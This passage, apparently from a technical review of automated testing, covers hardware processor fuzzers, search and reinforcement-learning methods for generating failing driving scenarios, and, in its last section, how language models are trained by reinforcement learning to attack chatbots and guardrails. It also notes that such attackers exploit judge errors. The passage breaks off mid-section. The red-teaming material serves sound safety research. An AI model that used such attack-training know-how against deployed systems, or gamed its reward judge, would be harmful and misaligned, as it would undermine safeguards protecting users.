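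They also report that Cascade is 28 times faster than TheHuzz, but they did not compare the two directly. TheHuzz was not publicly available, so they compared Cascade with DifuzzRTL and combined the result with TheHuzz's published speedup over DifuzzRTL. The direct comparison with DifuzzRTL is much stronger evidence of Cascade's speed.

Cascade used no feedback, so its lead must come from the quality of its programs, the speed of testing, or both. Solt and colleagues partly separated these two factors by limiting Cascade to programs of a fixed length, from one randomised instruction to 10,000. Even with one randomised instruction per program, Cascade took less than an hour of processor time to find two bugs that TheHuzz and a later fuzzer built on TheHuzz had missed. Longer programs found bugs much faster, and one bug appeared within 24 hours of processor time only with the longest programs.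 A longer program spreads its set-up time over more instructions, but it also creates longer chains of dependent calculations, so this experiment does not show which effect matters more.

RFUZZ, a mutation fuzzer that sets a chip's input pins directly, eventually covered more of the two simplest processors than Cascade did with its valid programs. Solt and colleagues suggest this was because RFUZZ could disturb the bus protocol, which no program running on the processor can do. RFUZZ made almost no progress on the more complex processors.

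### Generators that learn from feedback

Cascade generates every program in the same way, regardless of earlier test results. Several later fuzzers train a generator during the campaign, so the processor's results influence which programs the generator produces next.

GenHuzz uses a small language model to write RISC-V instructions one token at a time, and fine-tunes the model using coverage results. Abarajithan and colleagues note that this kind of training can make a model repeat whatever earned rewards in the past, so GenHuzz resets its model when coverage stops growing. The reset restores variety but discards what the model has learned. The model also has to learn the structure of a valid program from examples, and according to *HiFuzz*, some of its output can still fail after compilation.

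HiFuzz splits the work between two models trained by reinforcement learning. The program agent chooses one of 1,375 layouts, which combine settings such as the amount of memory and the number and length of the code blocks. The block agent then chooses the mix of instruction types for each block and how the block ends. A generator based on Cascade then writes the instructions and makes sure the program is valid.

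Coverage arrives only after the whole program has run, which makes it hard to tell which block deserved the credit. HiFuzz therefore gives the block agent an immediate reward for novelty. A separate model turns each block into a list of numbers, E(b), placing blocks that use similar parts of a processor close together. The reward is the distance to the nearest group of earlier blocks, whose centres are C₁, C₂ and so on:

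R = min over k of (1 − cos(E(b), Cₖ))

A block that resembles an earlier group scores close to 0. HiFuzz also measures coverage separately for each part of the processor, such as the divider or the data cache, and gives less weight to parts that earlier tests have covered almost completely. Without this adjustment, the agents could keep collecting rewards from the easy parts without testing the floating-point unit.

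The table shows results of 24-hour campaigns on Rocket, using DifuzzRTL's coverage measure. "Basic rewards" means HiFuzz's two agents without the novelty reward or the adjusted weights.

| Fuzzer | Tests run | Coverage points | Points per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DifuzzRTL | 17,025 | 133,971 | 8 |
| Cascade | 21,439 | 740,329 | 35 |
| HiFuzz, basic rewards | 14,885 | 777,916 | 52 |
| HiFuzz | 9,454 | 1,102,343 | 117 |

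HiFuzz reached 49% more coverage than Cascade with fewer than half as many tests, so the gain did not come from speed. Little of it can come from generating valid programs, since both fuzzers do that. The two agents alone beat Cascade by only 5%, and the improved rewards added another 42%. The paper's text gives 52% for that last step, which does not match its own table, and the separate figures for the two rewards are also hard to reconcile with the table.

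These numbers are the best evidence here that learning from feedback can help, but they come from single runs, and the gain is much smaller on other measures. HiFuzz executed 76.0% of the lines in Rocket's design, compared with Cascade's 73.5%. On CVA6, a processor with an unrelated design, HiFuzz's combined line and signal coverage was 7% higher than Cascade's. Cascade's valid programs reached more than five times the coverage of DifuzzRTL's broken ones, a far larger gain.

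*GoldenFuzz* (Wu, Rostami and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback to teach a language model to write valid programs. The model first learns from 10 million random instructions. It then writes blocks of six instructions and tries them on the reference simulator, where a block counts as valid if it runs without an error. Each test there takes about 0.004 seconds, compared with an average of 1.36 seconds on the simulated processor, so the model can make most of its early mistakes on the faster reference simulator.

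In the next stage, the model extends promising blocks into 30-instruction tests for the processor itself. Each coverage point that a new block reaches adds to its score. A point that the test had already reached is worth 0.1. A new one is worth

max(1 − f / 100,000, 0.1)

where f is how often other tests have reached it. The value falls slowly as the point becomes common, and reaches its minimum after 90,000 hits. GoldenFuzz pairs the best blocks with the worst and adjusts the model to make the better one of each pair more likely. It also keeps training on some older blocks, which gives the model less reason to settle on a narrow set of instructions.

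On three processors, GoldenFuzz achieved higher coverage than Cascade on every measure except one, where they tied. It also found five new vulnerabilities in CVA6 and two in a commercial processor. When Wu and colleagues removed the training on the reference simulator, coverage fell and the model produced more invalid blocks. So at least part of the gain comes from better-formed programs, which the model learned to write from feedback. The experiments did not include a version that learns validity but ignores coverage, so it is unclear how much the coverage feedback itself helps.

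Comparing the time taken to generate each test unfairly favours GoldenFuzz. On an ordinary processor, GoldenFuzz takes 0.34 seconds per test and Cascade takes 2.06 seconds. But Cascade is probably much faster per instruction, because its tests contain thousands of instructions and GoldenFuzz's contain 30.

### Starting from old bugs

A fuzzer can also improve its inputs by starting with better seeds. *SimFuzz* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 42 test programs from 37 bug reports about three RISC-V processors. Before any mutation, these programs switched 66.4% of the multiplexers in the target design. A thousand programs from Cascade switched 66.2%, and a thousand from Csmith switched 48.2%.

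SimFuzz mutates instructions inside each block but leaves the jumps alone, so the program mostly keeps its original path. It decides whether to accept a change by calculating how similar the new block is to the old one, based on the types of instruction, the parts of the processor they use and their operands. It does not use coverage. In the paper's text, SimFuzz accepts blocks whose similarity is above a threshold, but in the published algorithm it accepts those below it, so it is unclear whether SimFuzz keeps small changes or large ones.

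Lyu and colleagues compared SimFuzz with PathFuzz, which uses coverage feedback, on the same three sets of seeds. The table gives the share of multiplexers that each fuzzer switched.

| Seeds | SimFuzz | PathFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade programs | 62.8% | 68.4% |
| Csmith programs | 56.8% | 62.3% |
| Old bug reports | 73.2% | 71.3% |

The coverage-guided fuzzer was five to six points ahead with the generated seeds. With the old bug reports as seeds, SimFuzz was slightly ahead and ran fewer than half as many tests. The two tools also mutate programs differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, but the choice of seeds clearly mattered more than the choice of fuzzer. Turning off the similarity check in SimFuzz had only a moderate effect.

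Old bugs are useful seeds partly because designers repeat each other's mistakes. One instruction takes the number of an encryption round, which must be between 0 and 10, but the Rocket processor once accepted larger values. SimFuzz found the same mistake in XiangShan, a newer processor, and in its reference simulator. Twelve of the 17 bugs that SimFuzz found were in this simulator, so the total overstates the number of processor bugs.

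A fuzzer can cover more of a design by mutating old tests than by rerunning them unchanged. *ReFuzz* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 21,000 tests from one version of the BOOM processor and ran them unchanged on the next version. These tests covered 66.5% of the design, about the same as the 66.7% that a fuzzer reached from scratch. The ReFuzz fuzzer, which learns which old tests are worth mutating and when to move on to another, reached 70.6%.

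One bug shows why mutation was necessary. Both versions of BOOM sometimes counted a completed instruction twice, but the newer version did so for ten more instructions, including multiplication. A test that exposed the bug in the old version would not necessarily include any of those ten.

### Testing fuzzers on planted bugs

Engineers want to find bugs, and coverage is a proxy for that. But counting new bugs is a poor way to compare fuzzers, because each bug found makes the next one harder to find and nobody knows how many remain. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021) reports that, after decades of research, there was still no consensus on which fuzzing techniques work best, partly because real bugs with known causes are hard to collect.

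In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in processors instead. They studied 177 real bugs in open-source RISC-V processors and found that they could imitate them by changing either the conditions in a design or the sources of its signals. Their tool makes these changes automatically, then uses formal verification to prove that each one would make some program behave differently, so a fuzzer could in principle find every planted bug. The collection contains 90 bugs in three processors.

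According to Abarajithan and colleagues' summary of the experiments, two of the fuzzers found the same bugs with coverage feedback on or off. Using different seed programs did change which bugs they found. Bölcskei and colleagues also found that the fuzzers never reached large parts of the processors, and that their checks often missed bugs or raised false alarms.

*HiFuzz* later used 60 of these bugs, in Rocket and BOOM, and gave each fuzzer 24 hours per bug. DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each found 25, Cascade found 26 and HiFuzz found 30. On Rocket, Cascade had more than five times DifuzzRTL's coverage but found only 11 bugs to DifuzzRTL's 10. HiFuzz's four-bug lead over Cascade is small, and these were also single runs, so luck could explain much of it.

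Planted bugs are an imperfect substitute for real ones, and a fixed set cannot show how many unknown bugs a fuzzer would find. Still, these results make it hard to defend coverage as a measure of a fuzzer's quality. Most of the large improvements in coverage came from giving the processor better programs to run, and even those improvements exposed only a few more bugs on this benchmark.

### Why coverage feedback misses the point

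Abarajithan and colleagues found that the feedback guiding hardware fuzzers generally doesn't match the behaviour engineers want to check. Of the 52 fuzzers they surveyed, 32 use feedback from the structure of the design, such as which lines ran or which signals changed. Only one, NoCFuzzer, uses the kind of coverage list that verification engineers write for constrained random testing. Structural feedback is popular because a tool can extract it automatically from any design.

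To design a fuzzer's feedback, engineers start with a goal, choose a behaviour to look for, decide which signals would reveal it, and turn those signals into coverage or a score. Each step can lose information that later steps cannot recover. For example, if the goal is to stop one program from reading another's memory, but the feedback records only which signals have switched, the fuzzer has no basis for ranking a test that almost broke the protection above one that switched an unrelated wire.

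Coverage measurements can be badly skewed. Solt and colleagues found that signals switching between 0 and 1 made up 89% of the coverage points that TheHuzz could reach on Rocket. TheHuzz adds all types of points together, so switching one more signal counts as much as reaching a new state in the processor's control logic. DifuzzRTL rewards new combinations of register values even when the circuits they control have already taken every possible setting. *HiFuzz* points out a similar problem with ProcessorFuzz, where registers that change constantly, such as the count of completed instructions, can dominate the feedback, so the fuzzer can appear to make progress just by running more code.

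Feedback tied to the goal can work better. NoCFuzzer uses the time that packets spend waiting, as well as the engineers' coverage list, because it looks for cases where a packet never gets through. It reached difficult items on the list that constrained random testing missed within the same budget, although constrained random testing was faster on an easy part of the list. But somebody has to write the list and choose the score, which is the manual work that fuzzing is supposed to reduce.

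### Why chip companies have been slow to adopt fuzzing

Industrial use of hardware fuzzing is still at an early stage, partly because it requires manual work. The fuzzer's checks and its method of delivering inputs must suit the design being tested. An instruction generator works on many processors with the same instruction set, but other chip components use their own protocols. Someone must also examine the results, and many mismatches turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. Wu and colleagues needed 5 to 30 minutes to confirm and classify each of the five new vulnerabilities they found.

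According to Abarajithan and colleagues, most academic fuzzers also require companies to move their designs and checks into a custom environment, even though the companies already have working test environments in UVM. Fifty of the 52 fuzzers need some access to the inside of the design, and many depend on expensive commercial simulators. Published results are hard to reproduce because many papers do not give the version of the processor tested, and some fuzzers are not available. Few papers compare a fuzzer with well-developed constrained random testing, so companies have little evidence that switching would be worthwhile.

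Building a fuzzer into the existing environment removes some of these obstacles. *SymbFuzz* (2025) generates random inputs through UVM and, when coverage stops growing, uses a solver to add constraints that steer the tests towards unexplored behaviour. It found 14 new bugs, including a vulnerability in OpenTitan. Its coverage levelled off up to 6.8 times sooner than with random testing in UVM, though random testing with well-weighted constraints would be harder to beat.

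## How are driving scenarios that cause failures found?

Engineers can find simulated driving scenarios that cause failures by drawing them at random within constraints, by evolving them over many generations, or by training a model to control the other road users during the simulation. All three methods find failures, but it is less certain that the guided methods, evolution and learning, find more than random sampling. One careful replication overturned a published result that had favoured learning.

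### A cut-in as four numbers

In a cut-in, another car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the tested car. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) calls a verbal description like this a functional scenario. A logical scenario lists parameters and their ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value so that a simulator can run it. The table shows illustrative values for the cut-in.

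| Parameter | Concrete value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 25 m/s (90 km/h) | fixed |
| Speed of the other car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 15 to 25 m/s |
| Gap when the lane change begins | 20 m | 5 to 50 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 3 s | 2 to 5 s |

With the concrete values, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second. The time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, starts at four seconds. To avoid contact, the tested car must brake at a rate of at least

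a = c² / 2g

where c is the closing speed and g is the gap left when it starts to brake. If the car reacts halfway through the lane change, the gap is 12.5 metres and gentle braking of 1 m/s² is enough. If it reacts only when the lane change is complete, it needs 2.5 m/s². Another half a second of delay raises this to 5 m/s², which passengers would feel as hard braking.

### Drawing cut-ins at random

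Scenario languages let engineers write these ranges, and the rules that connect them, as a program that generates tests. In Scenic, a language from the University of California, Berkeley, each parameter can have a probability distribution, and a rule can require the other car to be slower than the tested one. Scenic draws a value for every parameter and draws again if the values break a rule, as the simplest chip solvers do. OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard from the industry body ASAM, describes road users, their actions and the constraints on them, and a separate tool chooses the values.

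*Test Scenario Generation for Driving Simulators Using Constrained Randomization Technique* (Khastgir, Dhadyalla and colleagues, 2017) applied constrained random testing to a driving simulator at the University of Warwick. The first level of randomisation varied the vehicles' paths, the environment and the traffic to produce 150 base scenarios. At the second level, the constraint tool exchanged data with the simulator in real time and generated 20 test cases for each scenario, for a total of 3,000 runs. For a cut-in, the base scenario might be a wet road with two lanes, and the 20 cases might vary the speeds and the gap.

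Yoav Hollander, who created the chip verification language e, co-founded the company Foretellix. Foretellix's *New Foretify™ Release Delivers a 10X Efficiency Boost* describes a constrained random generator that takes an OpenSCENARIO DSL scenario and a map. The generator picks a place on the map where the scenario can happen and works out the starting positions. A new seed moves the scenario to another place and changes its parameters.

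The generator also cannot fix the gap in advance, because the tested car may speed up or slow down before the other car reaches it. Chip solvers mostly avoid this problem. Foretellix's tool handles it by adjusting the other road users during the run to make the intended situation happen, then checking whether it did. Without that check, a run in which the cut-in never took place would count as a pass. Foretellix reports that early customers generated and ran complex scenarios more than ten times faster than with the previous version, though this figure doesn't measure how many failures they found.

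Random sampling works well for a scenario with so few parameters. If each value is equally likely within the ranges in the table, about 19% of cut-ins require braking harder than 4 m/s², even if the tested car reacts halfway through the lane change. Random sampling is slow when a failure also depends on other conditions. If the sun's angle and the moment a pedestrian steps out must each fall within a particular 1% of their range, only about one draw in 52,000 would meet all three conditions. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) reports that simulations took five minutes on average. At that speed, one computer would need about six months to produce one such test.

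### Evolving harder cut-ins

An example with two cut-ins shows how an evolutionary search makes tests harder. To keep the arithmetic simple, the fitness score here is the braking that the tested car needs if it reacts halfway through the other car's lane change. A real search would run the simulation and measure what the tested car did.

| Cut-in | Other car's speed | Gap | Duration | Braking needed |
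|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 20 m/s | 20 m | 3 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| Second parent | 17 m/s | 35 m | 2 s | 1.2 m/s² |
| Child after crossover | 17 m/s | 20 m | 3 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| Child after mutation | 17 m/s | 18 m | 3 s | 5.3 m/s² |

Neither parent scenario is demanding, but crossover combines the first parent's small gap with the second parent's low speed, and the resulting child scenario needs more than three times as much braking as either parent. A small random change to the gap, called a mutation, makes the child even more demanding.

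Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023), in *SCENORITA*, use this method on maps of real streets to test the planning software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Each generation has 30 scenarios with 10 to 30 road users each. The search treats every road user as an individual with its own type, size, speed, start and destination, and repeats five steps:

1. It runs the scenarios and gives each road user five scores. They measure how close it came to the tested car, and how far it made that car speed, straddle two lanes, accelerate sharply or brake hard.
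2. It selects parents. One road user beats another if it is at least as good on all five scores and better on one. The search prefers road users that no other beats, and uses variety to choose among equals.
3. It swaps some attributes between two road users in the same scenario.
4. It repairs invalid results. A swap with a car might give a pedestrian a speed of 50 km/h, so the search replaces this with a random value between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h.
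5. It randomly changes some attributes, and sometimes adds or removes a road user.

Using five scores avoids having to decide how many metres of distance are worth a given amount of braking. The search can keep both a road user that forces an emergency stop and one that comes very close without affecting the tested car. The repair step keeps the search within constraints, such as a speed between 8 and 110 km/h for cars.

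### When the other driver is to blame

The score for collisions is usually the smallest distance between the two cars during the run:

f = min over t of D(tested car at t, other car at t)

A shorter distance to another car counts as closer to failure, which can be misleading. A car that passes safely one metre away in the next lane counts as more dangerous than one that cuts in five metres ahead with a second left before impact. Time to collision would rank these two correctly, but it shows no danger from a car driving alongside at the same speed, even if that car is about to swerve.

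The smallest distance also doesn't indicate who caused a collision. Huai and colleagues examined a 12-hour run of AV-Fuzzer, an earlier evolutionary tool, in which 190 of 570 scenarios ended in a collision. None of these collisions exposed a fault in the tested car. In 69 of them, the other car hit it from behind, and in the other 121, the other car changed lanes recklessly and left too little room.

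SCENORITA's oracle excludes collisions in which the other car hits the tested car from behind or is crossing a lane boundary. This removes most of the false alarms but can also hide real failures. Suppose the other car in the first table drove at 17 m/s and took four seconds to change lanes. A tested car that never braked would hit it after 2.5 seconds. The oracle would exclude this collision because the other car was still crossing the lane boundary, but the tested car could have avoided it by braking at 2.7 m/s² from one second into the lane change.

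Huai and colleagues report that SCENORITA found 1,146 distinct violations, compared with 7 for AV-Fuzzer and 37 for AutoFuzz, another search tool. Only 62 of the 1,146 were collisions, and almost half were lane changes that took too long. The total also includes violations on two maps that the other tools could not use.

On the map where both were tested, SCENORITA found 431 violations and AV-Fuzzer found 7, a roughly 60-fold difference. But SCENORITA also ran about nine times as many scenarios, because it used a lighter simulation that could run several at once. Per scenario, it found about 7 times as many violations as AV-Fuzzer.

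The comparison with AutoFuzz is weaker. SCENORITA found 305 violations on their shared map in five 12-hour runs, while AutoFuzz found 37 in five runs of about an hour because it could not run for longer. AutoFuzz found more per hour and per scenario. This doesn't make it the better tool, because new kinds of violation get harder to find as a campaign goes on, and Huai and colleagues traced many of AutoFuzz's collisions to simulator faults. But the totals don't show how much better SCENORITA's search is. They also don't show how much the evolution helped, because neither of the other tools was random sampling.

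### Searching for new behaviour

A search that keeps only the most dangerous scenarios can produce many versions of the same one. Cheng and colleagues' tool, BehAVExplor, also keeps scenarios in which the tested car does something new. It divides each drive into overlapping one-second windows, describes the car's motion in each window by statistics such as average speed, and sorts the windows into ten groups. Each drive then becomes a sequence of group numbers, and the scenario counts as new if its sequence differs from every earlier one in at least 40% of positions.

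BehAVExplor keeps a scenario if it is new or if it came closer to a violation than its parent did. It also tracks how productive each scenario has been, making small changes to speeds and positions in productive scenarios and giving the other cars completely different routes in unproductive ones.

Cheng and colleagues included a random baseline, which picked existing scenarios at random and changed them without feedback. They ran every method on Apollo for 12 hours, five times per scenario. The table shows the average number of violations per run, with the number of distinct kinds in brackets. SAMOTA is an evolutionary tool that uses a model that takes little compute to predict the results of some simulations.

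| Method | Crossing a junction | Turning left | Following a lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.8 (6.2) | 34.4 (4.8) | 15.6 (4.4) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 33.8 (6.8) | 48.4 (5.8) | 29.8 (3.6) |
| SAMOTA | 27.2 (4.2) | 38.8 (4.4) | 13.6 (1.8) |
| BehAVExplor | 63.6 (9.4) | 78.0 (8.0) | 50.2 (5.6) |

BehAVExplor clearly beat random changes, but the older tools had mixed results against the same baseline. AV-Fuzzer found fewer violations than random at the junction and fewer distinct kinds of violation when following a lane. SAMOTA found fewer distinct kinds than random in all three scenarios, although it may have been at a disadvantage because Cheng and colleagues had to adapt it from a different driving system and simulator.

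### Training a model to control the traffic

Ul Haq and colleagues give an example of how a model trained by reinforcement learning could respond to the tested car during a run. The model makes it rain, thickens the fog and speeds up the car in front. When the tested car detects an empty road and accelerates, the model makes the car in front brake sharply.

The tool MORLOT tests TransFuser, a neural network that drives using a camera and a laser scanner, in the CARLA simulator. MORLOT controls the weather, the light, a pedestrian and the car in front. At every simulation step, it takes one small action, such as changing that car's throttle by 0.1 or its steering by 0.01. It tries to make TransFuser violate six requirements: stay in lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, reach the destination in time and obey traffic rules.

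MORLOT learns with a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a row for each state of the simulation and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, MORLOT updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (0.01 in MORLOT) sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ (0.9 in MORLOT) sets how much future rewards count. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 when a violation occurs.

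MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement. At each step, it uses the table for the requirement that gave the highest reward on the previous step, among those it has not yet violated. It starts with random actions, then relies increasingly on its tables over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour run. After that, 10% of its actions are still random.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random actions and two evolutionary methods on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each method had ten four-hour runs per route. MORLOT caused collisions with the car in front in every run on the straight road and the left turn, and in two runs on the right turn. None of the other methods caused such a collision on any route. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that MORLOT did better because it could observe the effect of each action and adapt, while the evolutionary methods had to choose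 a whole sequence of actions in advance.

### The replication of MORLOT

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random actions with the same driving system, routes and time limit but twice as many runs. In the published code, they found a setting called "RL" that changed how the program detected violations. Its default value, "true", suited MORLOT but not the random baseline.

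With this setting on, the program used only the distance between the objects to decide whether a random test had caused a collision. It missed collisions because that distance often stayed slightly above zero when the simulator's collision sensor registered contact. MORLOT didn't have this problem, because its code set the distance to the violation threshold whenever a sensor registered a collision. Turning the setting off let the random baseline use the sensors too.

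Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of the random baseline 20 times on each route, for 720 hours in total. The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When they used the same detection, MORLOT and random actions were statistically indistinguishable. They also violated similar numbers of different requirements, two to four of the six in each run, at a similar pace. The distance-only baseline reproduced the original paper's results, including the lack of collisions with the car in front. With sensors, the same random method caused an average of 1.5 such collisions per run on the straight road and 9.2 on the left turn.

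The replication did not rerun the two evolutionary methods. They had also recorded no collisions with the car in front, so the same setting may have affected them.

Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. First, it almost never encountered the same state twice. The code identified each state by the unrounded values of all 19 variables, although the original paper described dividing the road into a grid and rounding other values. A tiny difference in speed therefore created a new row in the table, which used nothing learned from similar states. The table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

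Rounding might not have been enough to fix this. With the step sizes in the original paper, weather, fog and light alone have about 100,000 combinations. A four-hour run has roughly 120,000 steps at most, since each simulation takes five minutes and has no more than about 2,500 steps.

The second reason was that two of the rewards were unhelpful. Fixed objects such as traffic signs were often fairly close to the tested car, so the requirement to avoid them produced high rewards even though no method ever violated it. Once MORLOT had violated the easier requirements, it kept choosing actions from the table for fixed objects and wasted the rest of its time. The reward for making the car miss its destination was highest at the start of the route and fell as the car drove, almost regardless of what MORLOT did.

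### Replacing the table with a neural network

Giamattei and colleagues then built an agent that did beat random testing on two of the three routes. It used a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table, so it can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. They also simplified the task to a single requirement, avoiding the car in front, and compared the new agent with random actions and with Q-learning on that task.

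On the straight road and the right turn, the new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random actions. On the straight road, it found its first collision about an hour earlier on average and matched the random method's total in less than half the time. Q-learning was no better than random actions, even with only one requirement. This suggests that the improvement came from the network and that simplifying the task was not enough.

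On the left turn, the new agent caused significantly fewer collisions than random actions did. It had learned to reduce the distance between the two cars, because the reward encouraged this most of the time. On this route, it steered the car in front closer to the tested car without causing a crash. The much larger reward for a collision came too rarely to change this behaviour.

Random actions did well on the left turn because of the road layout. Only 4 of the 17 actions affect the steering or throttle of the car in front, and opposite actions cancel out. After 100 random actions, the steering has typically moved by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The car in front therefore went almost straight, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and ended up partly blocking the lane, where TransFuser drove into it.

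TransFuser's collisions on the other routes were similar. It failed to avoid a car that had stopped partly in its lane, usually after that car had hit an obstacle. The new agent became good at producing this situation, so its higher count doesn't mean it found more kinds of fault.

Giamattei and colleagues suggest three improvements:

- The reward could use the estimated probability of a collision, which takes speeds and directions into account as well as distance.
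- The agent could record positions relative to the tested car, so that the same situation looks the same anywhere on the road.
- Each action could last longer or represent a whole manoeuvre.

The last change would matter a lot for a cut-in, because an agent that can choose "change lane" needs one decision, while MORLOT has to choose the same small steering change many times in a row.

### Adaptive stress testing and likely failures

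MORLOT limits the size of each change to keep its scenarios physically possible, but as Ul Haq and colleagues acknowledge, a possible scenario may still be unlikely. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely scenario in which a system fails. Lee and colleagues first used it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and others later applied it to cars.

The method needs a model of how probable each disturbance is in ordinary traffic. A disturbance might be a sudden change in another car's speed or an error in a sensor reading. One common form of the reward is:

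- log p(x | s) for each disturbance x, where p is its probability in the current situation s
- 0 if the run ends in a failure
- −(A + B × d) if the run ends without a failure, where d is the distance from failure and A and B are large constants

The sum of the log probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable. Without the large penalty, the adversary's best strategy would be to produce ordinary traffic. Making the penalty depend on d helps the adversary learn from near misses.

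In the cut-in, suppose the other car's braking in each half-second differs from its usual level by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². One path to a collision has five consecutive half-seconds with 1 m/s² of extra braking. Another has a single half-second with 5 m/s². Both slow the car by an extra 2.5 m/s. Leaving out the terms that are the same for both paths, the first has a total reward of −2.5 and the second −12.5. The first is therefore about 22,000 times as likely under this model, so the adversary should choose it if both cause a collision.

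The search's preference for likely failures is only as reliable as its probability model. If real drivers brake suddenly more often than a normal distribution predicts, the search will underestimate how likely sudden braking is. Finding the most likely failure also doesn't show how often the car will fail, because many less likely failures may add up to a greater risk.

A likely failure may also be one that the tested car could not have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into it while it is stopped. Giamattei and colleagues note that Corso and colleagues changed the reward in 2019 to favour failures that were avoidable and different from one another. Other adversaries imitate human drivers to keep their behaviour plausible.

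### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A fair random baseline draws tests from the same constraints as the guided method, uses the same checks and gets the same simulation time. Some recent studies make other comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training an adversary to make a car violate several requirements at once. One combined the goals into a single reward with equal weights. The other kept a separate reward for each goal and varied how much each one counted during training.

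On six roads in CARLA, an adversary with separate rewards tended to find more violations and covered a wider range of scenarios than one with a combined reward, but the violations it found were less severe. This comparison cannot show whether either adversary is better than random sampling.

In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) let the driving system control several cars in the same scenario. In one example, the tested car avoids a car that follows a fixed program. When the driving system controls both cars, with starting points and destinations unchanged, they collide because each keeps reacting to the other. Their evolutionary tool, EVITA, favours scenarios that use as few cars as possible and in which cars change their plans often, and in new ways, because of other road users or traffic signals.

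EVITA produced a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier evolutionary tool. Cavaleri and colleagues ran both tools for the same amount of time, repeated each experiment ten times and tested each tool in the other's simulation environment as well as its own. The controls were careful, but DoppelTest was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much better EVITA is than random generation.

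*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists several studies that still use random baselines, along with many that compare a new method only with earlier generators. Results from different papers are hard to combine. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation and found no standard measures for evaluating the results.

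Shared software could make it easier to compare testing methods fairly. Drivora, Cheng and Briand's testing platform, connects to 12 driving systems through one interface and can run scenarios in parallel. Cheng and Briand plan to use it for a broad comparison of testing methods and to add reinforcement learning.

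## How is a language model trained to attack another?

A language model can learn to attack another through reinforcement learning, the method MORLOT used to learn to control traffic. MORLOT had only a few possible actions, and its simulator registered collisions. An attacking language model can write any text, and no sensor can detect whether a reply is harmful, so another model, called the judge, usually scores the replies. The attacker gets better at eliciting whatever replies the judge rewards, including harmless ones that the judge mistakenly scores as harmful.

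### From a list of questions to a trained attacker

In 2022, Perez and colleagues searched for offensive replies from a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions for the chatbot, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

The researchers first used Gopher without further training, giving it the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone and letting it continue until they had half a million questions. The classifier labeled 3.7% of the replies offensive, giving them 18,444 failures to learn from. They then put some of the successful questions into the prompt as examples, trained the attacker to imitate them, and finally used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the classifier's estimate of how likely a reply was to be offensive.

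Reinforcement learning raised the share of questions that got an offensive reply to over 40%, but 78% of the questions in that version contained the same word. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those of paid human testers and about as likely to get an offensive reply. However, 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different failures.

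### Comparing attacks with the group average

Many recent attackers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve mathematics problems. Earlier methods usually trained an extra model, often as large as the one being improved, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

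*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version used at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It attacks guardrails, the filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks on each of four goals. The system under test responds, a scorer gives each attack a reward between 0 and 1, and training then adjusts the attacker. Over 50 rounds, the attacker writes 2,400 attacks.

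The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the attack's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others on the same goal:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attack i. Suppose four attacks on one goal get rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first attack more likely and the last two less likely, and the second has no effect. Every word in an attack gets the same advantage, so the method does not identify which words made the attack work.

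Each attack is compared only with others on the same goal, so high scores on an easy goal do not hide the differences between attacks on a hard one. However, dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in score into strong signals. Liu and colleagues therefore add 0.1 to the standard deviation. The table shows how this affects the best attack in a group.

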